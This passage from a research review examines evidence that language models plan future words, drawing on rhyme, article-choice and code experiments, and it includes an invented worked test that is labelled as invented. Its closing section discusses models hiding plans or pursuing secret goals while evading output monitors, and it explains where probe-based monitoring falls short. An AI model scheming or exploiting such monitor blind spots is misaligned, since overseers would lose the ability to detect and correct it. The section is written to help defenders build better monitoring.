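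*h*′ = *h* + 1.5 (m₂ − m₁)

where m₁ is the average for the original answer and m₂ the average for the new one. This is called steering. If the two averages were (2, 1) and (4, 0), it would add (3, −1.5). Steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made "an" rarer and "a" more common, and this pattern held in all 23 models.

The change in the article might have caused the change in the noun, instead of the noun's representation causing both. Maar and colleagues tested this with arithmetic questions, such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Gemma3 27B, a Google model, normally answers that there "are 3". When they steered it towards 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so steering must have added some information about the number as well as the verb.

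This is a neat control, but the example is a favourable one. Across the test questions with the answer 3, steering changed the verb only 9.4% of the time and the number 9%. There were ten such questions, so the one about keys could account for nearly all the changed verbs.

### Steering a whole line of verse

Maar and colleagues also steered rhymes. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and for each group averaged the hidden states at the end of 85 first lines. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it could write "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed correctly.

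Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the second line set up the rhyme. They removed the couplet's first line and the second line's last word, then had the model complete the second line without steering. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, it might again choose "trick". Models chose a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme group, they chose a word from that group at a similar rate. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with one billion parameters plan.

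Part of this effect could come from meaning. "Night", "light" and "bright" share a topic as well as a sound, so a line about the moon may end in any of them even without a planned rhyme. The chance level Maar and colleagues used, the average frequency of the other rhyme groups, doesn't account for this. They could check by ending first lines with words related in meaning but not in sound, such as "evening" or "lamp", and counting how often the second lines still end in "-ight".

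Hanna and Ameisen also studied couplets, but found little backward planning. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and added features for another rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The largest Qwen model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming rate of about 60%. Its intermediate words changed too. But when Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and kept steering towards the new rhyme, the model produced that rhyme equally often after the old intermediate words and the new ones, so the new words had apparently not made the rhyme more likely.

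When they traced how Qwen normally finds a rhyme, they saw something closer to improvisation. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line ending became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line, from which it copied information about the sound. The rhyme began to influence the model's words only after this.

In a minority of couplets, the larger Qwen models had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen injected such features into 100 simple story openings. The larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that fitted the word, but few outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted to it. This looks like planning a short phrase rather than a whole line.

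### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui could predict the rhyme from the line break using probes. To test whether models use that information, they copied a hidden state from one couplet into another. For instance, they ran one prompt whose first line ended in "fright" and another whose first line ended in "fear", then copied a state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. In one successful case, the edited model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

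They did this with 14 models from three families, at the rhyme word and at the line break. Copying the state at the rhyme word worked in most of them. Copying it at the line break clearly worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where doing so at the best layer produced the new rhyme in 63% of runs. In that model, copying at the rhyme word worked in early layers and stopped working around layer 30 of 62, just as copying at the line break began to work. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying at the line break had almost no effect at any layer, even though probes could decode the rhyme there.

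In those models, the information at the line break may just have been left over from the first line and not used. Even Gemma's result is evidence only for forward planning, because the prompts already contained the first few words of the second line and Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme.

Edits at the rhyme word need particular care because, in an early layer, the hidden state at "fright" mostly records the word "fright". Replacing it with the state at "fear" is much like editing the prompt, and any model that can rhyme should respond. Much of Maar and colleagues' steering acted on the last word of the line in lower layers, so it may have changed what the model had read rather than a word it had already chosen. Steering from one word to another that rhymes with it, such as from "rabbit" to "habit", tests that choice better. Maar and colleagues tried this at the line break with "light" and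 "night". The probability of a word changed by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, and they suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

### Planning in computer code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the researchers classified the rhyme as improvised.

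Their definition of planning requires a feature that promotes a later token. Suppressing that feature must change the next token and at least one token after it, and must remove the later token from the output. They applied this test to 60 short Python programming tasks that the model could solve. The model planned in 13 of them and improvised in 11, and the other 36 got neither label.

In one task, the model had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. Its solution needed a comma, followed by an instruction containing "1", Python's index for the second item. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features that promoted "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. They infer that it had originally written the comma because it planned to write "1".

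That doesn't quite follow. After the bracket closed, there was no place for "1", so it may have disappeared only because the comma was missing. Based on Maar and colleagues' control with "is", researchers could keep the suppression in place but supply the comma and the other original tokens, then see whether "1" still becomes less likely.

Another of the 13 cases can't be a plan in the usual sense. The model was instructed to write a function to find a tetrahedral number, and the earliest feature that passed the test was at the word "find". At that point the model had not yet processed the words that specify the problem, so its hidden state couldn't contain a choice of formula. The feature may still affect the solution, but this case shows that a feature can meet all the criteria without being a plan.

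### How far the definitions explain the disagreement

Some of the results differ because the researchers tested different models. Gemma-2-2B can improvise the couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned without any contradiction. In other cases the researchers required different things:

| What had to change | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The last word of the line and the words before it | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planned-word features in about half of the poems |
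| The rhyme, with the new line leading to it even without the first line | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Planning in all, weaker in small models |
| The rhyme, with the new line making it easier to reach | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Forward planning in the larger models, little backward planning |
| The rhyme, after an edit at the line break | 14 open models, up to 70 billion parameters | Clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B |
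| The next token, a token after it, and the presence of a later token | Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 60 programming tasks, but not the carrot couplet |

The disagreement about couplets arises partly because one test is harder to pass than the other. Maar and colleagues test whether a line by itself leads to the target rhyme more often than chance, so a slight tendency is enough. Hanna and Ameisen test whether the line helps while the model is still being pushed towards that rhyme. The push may leave little for the line to add, so their test could miss weak backward planning. Running both tests on the same Qwen lines would show how much of the disagreement remains.

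The a/an results also differ less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether models chose the right article, and small models failed. Maar and colleagues measured whether steering changed how often each article appeared. They showed the models one example with "a" and one with "an" beforehand, and kept only easy questions. A model can respond to steering even if it doesn't choose the right article by itself. Hanna and Ameisen also found relevant features in models that performed poorly, and they call this nascent planning.

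The distances vary because the tasks require different ones. An article is one word before its noun, while a couplet allows a plan to last a whole line. The evidence for plans that long, with the intermediate words chosen to suit a particular last word, comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. These results don't show how many words ahead language models plan in general.

### Preparing for later or just leaving useful traces

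A model may store information that helps with later tokens because training rewarded it for doing so. Or it may store the information because it helps with the next token, and later tokens happen to benefit too. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls the first case pre-caching and the second breadcrumbs.

They separated the two by changing how models learn. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors at all tokens in a text. The computation at token *i* affects the error there, but it also affects errors further on, because later tokens read its hidden states. If θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at token *i*, and ℓⱼ for the error at token *j*, the adjustment depends on

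Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with *j* ≥ *i*

Each term measures how a small change in the computation at token *i* would alter the error at token *j*. The terms with *j* = *i* train the model to predict the next token, and those with *j* > *i* train it to compute information that helps with later predictions. Wu and colleagues' "myopic" training keeps the first kind and drops the second. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states to improve predictions at later tokens.

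To confirm that the method detects preparation, the researchers invented a task that requires it. At each step, a small network received a random number *x* and a switch. It had to repeat *x* when the switch was off and add up sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers when the switch was on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a network. It can instead compute and save each sine as the number arrives, even though that step's output doesn't depend on it.

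Ordinary training produced networks that did this, even when the switch was on in only 1% of steps and a saved sine had a 90% chance of never being used. In that setting, their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero. A linear probe could recover the sine of the current number after the first layer. It couldn't have done so from the number alone, because a number and its sine have almost no linear relation here.

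For ordinary English, the difference was small. Wu and colleagues trained versions of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch, and measured the error as the average of −log p for the correct next token:

| Version of GPT-2 | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Context reduced the error by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so the myopic model kept 94% of the benefit. The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where there was little earlier information to use, and fell behind as the text grew longer. Wu and colleagues concluded that, in small language models, later predictions mostly reuse information computed to predict the immediate next word (the "breadcrumbs" explanation).

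In another family of models, Pythia, the gap widened with size, up to the largest model tested, at 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers started from models already trained in the ordinary way, so part of this gap may come from having to adapt to the new method. They also used texts of only 64 tokens, so the tests could not detect preparation over longer distances. The results are from 2024, and the models were far smaller than today's.

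The a/an experiments show why a representation can be both a breadcrumb and a plan. Representing "accountant" immediately helps a model predict "an", so even myopic training would reward that representation. The sines are pre-cached without being a plan, because saving one doesn't select any later output. Representing "rabbit" at a line break is closer to pre-caching, since it does little to help predict whether the next word should be "His".

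Later studies have mostly edited trained models instead of removing the incentive to prepare. They broadly agree that planning increases with model size, though their measures differ from the myopic gap. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the model always continues from the correct text, even after failing to predict a word such as "an". Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its mistakes.

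No experiment here tests that suggestion directly. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B also planned, but sometimes towards the wrong token. The base version solved 7 of the 13 tasks on which the instruction-trained version planned, and all 11 on which that version improvised.

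### Edits that mislead

A large enough edit will change almost any output. In one programming task, Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature so strongly that Gemma produced a stream of "the". This removed the later token, as their definition requires, but it also removed the rest of the normal output. They put such cases in a "can't say" category. Strong edits are common in other studies too. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced antonym features with synonym features in Haiku, they used six times the normal activity, and the output changed only once the edit reached about four times.

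Researchers should therefore try a range of strengths, report the weakest that works, and check that the text still makes sense. They can test whether the particular feature matters by comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. Ma and Rui avoided choosing a strength by copying a hidden state from a real run, though a copied state may still clash with the surrounding text. As controls, they copied in a list of zeros or a state from a sentence about the weather, which produced the new rhyme occasionally at most.

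An edit can also make a word more likely everywhere. Suppose injecting "green" gives the word a 10% chance at each of the next eight positions. It will then appear at least once in 57% of outputs (1 − 0.9⁸), even without a plan, so counting how often the word appears can't show that the model planned it. Researchers should check the word's probability at every position, since a plan should raise it mainly where the word fits. They should also move the edit to other tokens, as Lindsey and colleagues did, and test whether the preceding words change to suit the new word. Holding other features fixed, as in the a/an experiment, shows how much of the effect comes from the edit directly promoting the word.

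Changes in the preceding words can also mislead, because a "rabbit" feature may shift the whole poem towards animals. A good control is a second word on the same topic that needs different wording before it. For example, "elephant" and "whale" both name large animals, but "elephant" needs "an" before it and "whale" needs "a".

An edit can fail to change the output even when the model has a plan, because the same information may reach the end of the line by two routes. If either route is enough, blocking one doesn't change the output. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma3 27B could still rhyme when they stopped it from reading only the last word of the first line or only the line break, but it largely failed when they blocked both.

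Ma and Rui found the same problem inside the layers. Editing any single attention head, a part of a layer that copies information between tokens, had no measurable effect. Editing the three most relevant heads together had almost no effect, but editing five produced the new rhyme in 46% of runs. A stricter version, which isolated the path from the rhyme word through those heads, reached 57%, close to the 63% from replacing the whole hidden state. Editing random sets of heads had no effect. A negative result is therefore convincing only if several routes were edited together, and finding no effect from edits at the line break doesn't rule out a plan somewhere else.

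Finally, researchers tend to publish the examples that worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are a biased sample. Such examples can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. Small samples cause a similar problem. Ma and Rui's 63% comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 runs each, and its 95% confidence interval is 48% to 78%.

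As with probes, researchers should choose the layer, token and strength of the edit on one set of prompts and test them on another. They should decide on the rule for success and the list of test prompts beforehand, and report every case, including those in which they found no plan to edit.

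## A worked test of a claimed plan in a language model

Researchers who study rhymes have used different criteria for what counts as a plan, so this section applies every check in order to one claim, that a model has chosen the last word of a couplet's second line before it starts writing that line. The test, its example couplets and its results are invented. Real results appear with the name of the study that found them.

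### Choosing what counts as success

Suppose the first line is "The children stopped to watch the fading light", and the model's second line ends in "night". The claim is about why the model wrote "night" rather than another word that rhymes with "light". A probe that predicts the "-ight" sound, or an edit that changes it to another sound, shows only that the model keeps track of the rhyme it needs, which can be worked out from the first line.

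The researchers therefore give each couplet five candidate words from one rhyme family, here "night", "flight", "height", "sight" and "bright". They leave out couplets whose first line already contains a candidate, since the model might represent that word only because it has just read it. Nainani and colleagues put such cases in their "can't say" category.

"Night" is a much more common ending than "height", so a probe could do well by always guessing "night". To prevent this, the researchers choose test couplets in which the model uses each candidate equally often. They use 25 rhyme families, with five words per family and four couplets per word, or 500 couplets in total. Always guessing the same word in a family is then right 20% of the time.

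Suitable first lines can be hard to find. Maar and colleagues wanted lines after which a model would end the couplet with one chosen word, "night" or "light", at least 80% of the time. They started with 20 couplets for each word, and only a handful qualified.

The model in this test always picks the most likely token, so the results apply only when it is used that way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against making a model's output less random just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. To test a chatbot that samples its words, the researchers could keep its normal settings, have it write the second line of each couplet 20 times, and average the scores for each couplet.

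### Splitting the data

Each rhyme family goes entirely into either the training set or the test set. If "-ight" couplets were in both, the probe could learn that first lines about the evening usually lead to "night". As usual with probes, first lines from one template stay in the same set, and the researchers choose the layer and settings on a third set of rhyme families.

This split rules out the simplest kind of probe, which has one output for each possible word. If "night" never appears in training, such a probe can't learn when to choose it. The researchers instead fit a linear regression that predicts the static embedding of the last word, then pick whichever of the five candidates has the embedding closest to the prediction.

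### Comparing two probes on the same couplets

Using the hidden state at the line break, the probe predicts the right word for 46% of the test couplets, more than twice the chance level. But a second probe gets 41% right using only the static embeddings of the first line. The researchers compress both inputs to the same number of values. A line about children at dusk suggests "night" and a line about pilots suggests "flight", whether or not a model has chosen either word. This baseline serves the same purpose as the passive controls that Schönmann and colleagues used for the brain.

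The hidden state's advantage is 5 percentage points, which could be luck. The standard error estimates how much a result would typically vary from one sample of couplets to another. If the researchers treat the two scores as coming from separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 500 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 500) ≈ 0.031

The difference is then about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2. But both probes saw the same couplets, and a couplet that is easy for one tends to be easy for the other. The researchers should therefore compare them couplet by couplet:

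| | First-line probe right | First-line probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe right | 165 | 65 |
| Hidden-state probe wrong | 40 | 230 |

Only the 105 couplets on which one probe was right and the other wrong help to show which is better. If the probes were equally good, each of these couplets would be equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's test, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes for this kind of comparison, gives

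(65 − 40) / √(65 + 40) ≈ 2.4

The difference is now 2.4 standard errors, and Miller's formula for paired scores gives almost the same result. To compare several baselines at once, researchers can use the repeated-measures analysis in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which reduces to the paired test when there are only two.

The paired test still treats the 500 couplets as independent, although they come from only 25 rhyme families. Suppose the hidden state's advantage has a correlation of 0.05 between couplets in the same family. With 20 couplets per family, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ 1.4, and the difference falls to about 1.7 standard errors. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions could more than triple the standard error of a real evaluation. The researchers should report the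 result that accounts for rhyme families, and adding new families would help them more than adding couplets to existing ones.

If the correlation within families is negligible, the 2.4 stands, and the result is reasonable evidence that a linear regression can recover the last word more easily from the hidden state than from the first line's static embeddings. It isn't evidence that the model has already chosen the word, because the hidden state may just represent the scene better. It combines "children", "watch" and "fading", while the static embeddings represent them separately.

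The researchers could test this with a second model that reads the same first lines but ends the couplets differently. If the second model's hidden states predict the first model's endings as well as the first model's own hidden states do, a good description of the scene is enough to explain the result.

The probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Hanna and Ameisen found a clear example when they asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the hidden states at the end of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well in three models, with scores of about 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced those hidden states, at every layer, with the ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The edited models wrote that other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change.

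### Replacing the hidden state

For the couplets, the researchers need a donor, another run of the model whose hidden states they can copy. They change one word of the first line to make it "The pilots stopped to watch the fading light", and the model now ends the couplet with "flight". They then copy the hidden states at the line break, at every layer, from the pilots' run into the children's run. Both runs require the same rhyme, so the edit can't succeed just by changing the rhyme.

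The line break is the last token before the second line, so copying its states at every layer also makes the model start with the donor's first word. That word alone might lead to "flight". To prevent this, the researchers supply the original first word after the edit and let the model continue.

The model ends the line with the donor's word in 60 of 200 cases. After a random change of the same size to the hidden states, it does so in 8 of 200. The difference is 26 percentage points, or more than seven standard errors if the cases are independent. If the 200 cases come from only a few pairs of first lines, the researchers should again allow for the grouping. In Gemma-3-27B, the one model where Ma and Rui clearly changed the rhyme by intervening at the line break, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across five pairs.

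This is much better evidence than the probe provides, because it shows that the hidden state at the line break affects which rhyming word the model writes. But a random change is a weak control because it doesn't carry another topic. The copied state might make the model write about flying, which could then lead it to "flight".

A stricter control copies the state from a different line about pilots, which the model ends with "height". If the model then produces "height", the state carries information about the particular word. If it produces "flight" as often as it did with the original donor, the topic is the better explanation.

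The edit also failed to produce the donor's word in 140 of the 200 cases. The model can still read the first line directly, so it may have more than one way to produce "night". It may also have only a preference at the line break, which later words can strengthen or overturn. If so, it would be too strong to say that the model "has chosen" a word by then.

The researchers also need to check where the donor's word appears. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) injected features for a new rhyming word at a line break while Gemma 2 2B wrote the last line of a poem. The injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The edit raised the number of lines ending in the new rhyme family from 21 to 38, but all 38 contained the injected word. Without the edit, 20 of the 21 did not contain it.

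### Checking the words in between

If the model chose "flight" early and prepared for it, steering it towards a new rhyme should change the middle of the line too. Some change is likely after any edit, so Hanna and Ameisen used ordinary random sampling as a baseline. They counted how many tokens an edited line of verse shared with the original before the two diverged. Steering changed the line no more than sampling did in the two smallest Qwen models, but it changed the line more in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

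A changed middle must also suit the new ending. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's stories, "a small, curious fox" enters a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious, so those words aren't specific to "fox".

In the couplet test, the researchers remove the first line and the last word of the second, then ask the unedited model which of the five candidates best completes the second line. It picks the donor's word for 52 of the 200 edited lines and 34 of the 200 original lines, a difference of 9 percentage points, or about 2.2 standard errors.

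The test should use all 200 edited lines, not just the 60 that ended in the donor's word, "flight". If the edit changed the middle of each line at random, some lines would happen to suit "flight" and would be more likely to end in it. The 60 lines would then seem to lead up to "flight" even though the model had not prepared for it.

The topic could still explain this result, because a line that mentions the sky suits "flight". The researchers should therefore repeat the check with the donor that ends in "height". If the new middles favour "height" over "flight", the model is probably choosing words to suit a particular ending. That would meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for a plan.

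### Which problems carry over from brain research

In a famous brain-imaging study, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts this study as a warning about false findings and reports similar ones in language-model research, where probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

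Many of the other problems with brain studies also arise in language models, but some depend on how researchers record the brain:

| Problem in brain research | Check for the couplet test | Does the problem transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier words are correlated with later ones | Give the same kind of probe static embeddings of the first line | Fully |
| Related samples fall in both the training and test sets | Hold out whole rhyme families | Fully |
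| Researchers choose electrodes using the test data | Choose the layer, token and type of edit on separate couplets | Fully |
| Word position or sentence length explains the fit | Add a baseline that uses only position and length | Fully |
| An analysis finds patterns in noise | Repeat it on a network with random weights | Fully |
| The code before a word differs from the code after it | Test the probe at other tokens and layers | Partly, because an edit can work whatever the code |
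| A good fit doesn't show that the brain uses the information | Replace the hidden state and compare the endings | Partly, because it affects probes but edits can address it |
| Electrodes cover only part of the brain | Edit several tokens and layers together | Partly, because every state is available but researchers can still look in the wrong place |
| Blood flow responds slowly | None needed, because each token has its own hidden states | Not at all |
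| Sensor noise hides the signal | None needed, because the same text gives the same states | Not at all |

The passive control is also fairer for a language model than for brain recordings, because the hidden states and the static embeddings are both free of sensor noise. The researchers still need standard errors, because they have only a sample of couplets.

Whether a word is represented in the same code before and after it appears matters less in a language model than in a brain. Temporal generalisation tests for this match, which is necessary for pre-activation but not for a plan, because a plan only has to influence what the model writes.

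### When the test finds nothing

If the hidden-state probe had scored 41%, the same as the baseline, the model might still have chosen the word by the line break. It could have stored the choice at a different token or in a form that a linear regression can't read.

Replacing the whole hidden state is a better test because it also replaces any plan stored there, however the plan is encoded. After the feature edits failed, Jacopin used this method on Gemma 2 2B with pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme. Copying the state at the line break from a donor poem into the other poem, at every layer, produced the donor's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The states differed between the poems, so the line break contained some information about the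 third line's last word, but the model didn't measurably use it to choose the rhyme.

Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than "refuted". The result is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't carry the rhyme at the line break in these poems, but it doesn't rule out a plan at another token or in a larger model. When Ma and Rui replaced the states at the line break in every layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the donor's rhyme in 67% of runs, while none of the 13 other models did so in more than 7%.

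Researchers who report a negative result should also report the largest effect their test could have missed. Suppose the edit in the couplet test had produced the donor's word in 10 of 200 cases, against 8 of 200 for the random change. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 5. The researchers could conclude that replacing this state raises the rate of the donor's word by at most about 5 percentage points on couplets like these, but not that the model doesn't plan.

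The researchers also need to show that their test can give a positive result. Jacopin left Llama 3.2 1B out of the copying experiment because it rhymed in no more than 8% of lines, too few to reveal a change of rhyme. For the couplets, the researchers could train a copy of the model to choose certain endings in advance, then check that their method finds those choices. If the method misses these known plans, its failure to find one elsewhere is only weak evidence that none exists.

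### Monitoring a model for undisclosed plans

These limits matter for detecting plans that a model doesn't reveal in its text. Hanna and Ameisen warn that hidden planning could let a model scheme, or pursue a secret goal, without alerting people who monitor its output. They saw little complex planning in the Qwen models they studied, but recommend watching for it as models grow.

The researchers with the couplets know the five possible words and can find a donor for each. Someone monitoring a model for hidden plans may not know what it might be planning, which makes the task harder. Replacing hidden states can help confirm a particular suspicion, but it is a poor way to search for plans nobody has thought of.

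Probes are easier to run on every response, but a probe with an average advantage over many couplets can still be unreliable on a single one. False alarms are also a problem when hidden plans are rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 involves a hidden plan, and a probe detects 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 responses, it flags 90 that involve a plan and 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of the flagged responses involve a plan.

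Developers should also compare the probe with a monitor that reads only the text. A request about hacking may set off both, whatever the model plans to do. The probe is worth adding only if it catches cases that the text monitor misses.

If the probe finds nothing, the model may still have hidden plans. Developers can estimate how much the probe misses by training models to follow known secret plans and counting how many it detects. Even then, a model may encode a plan it develops by itself differently from any plan the probe was trained or tested on.
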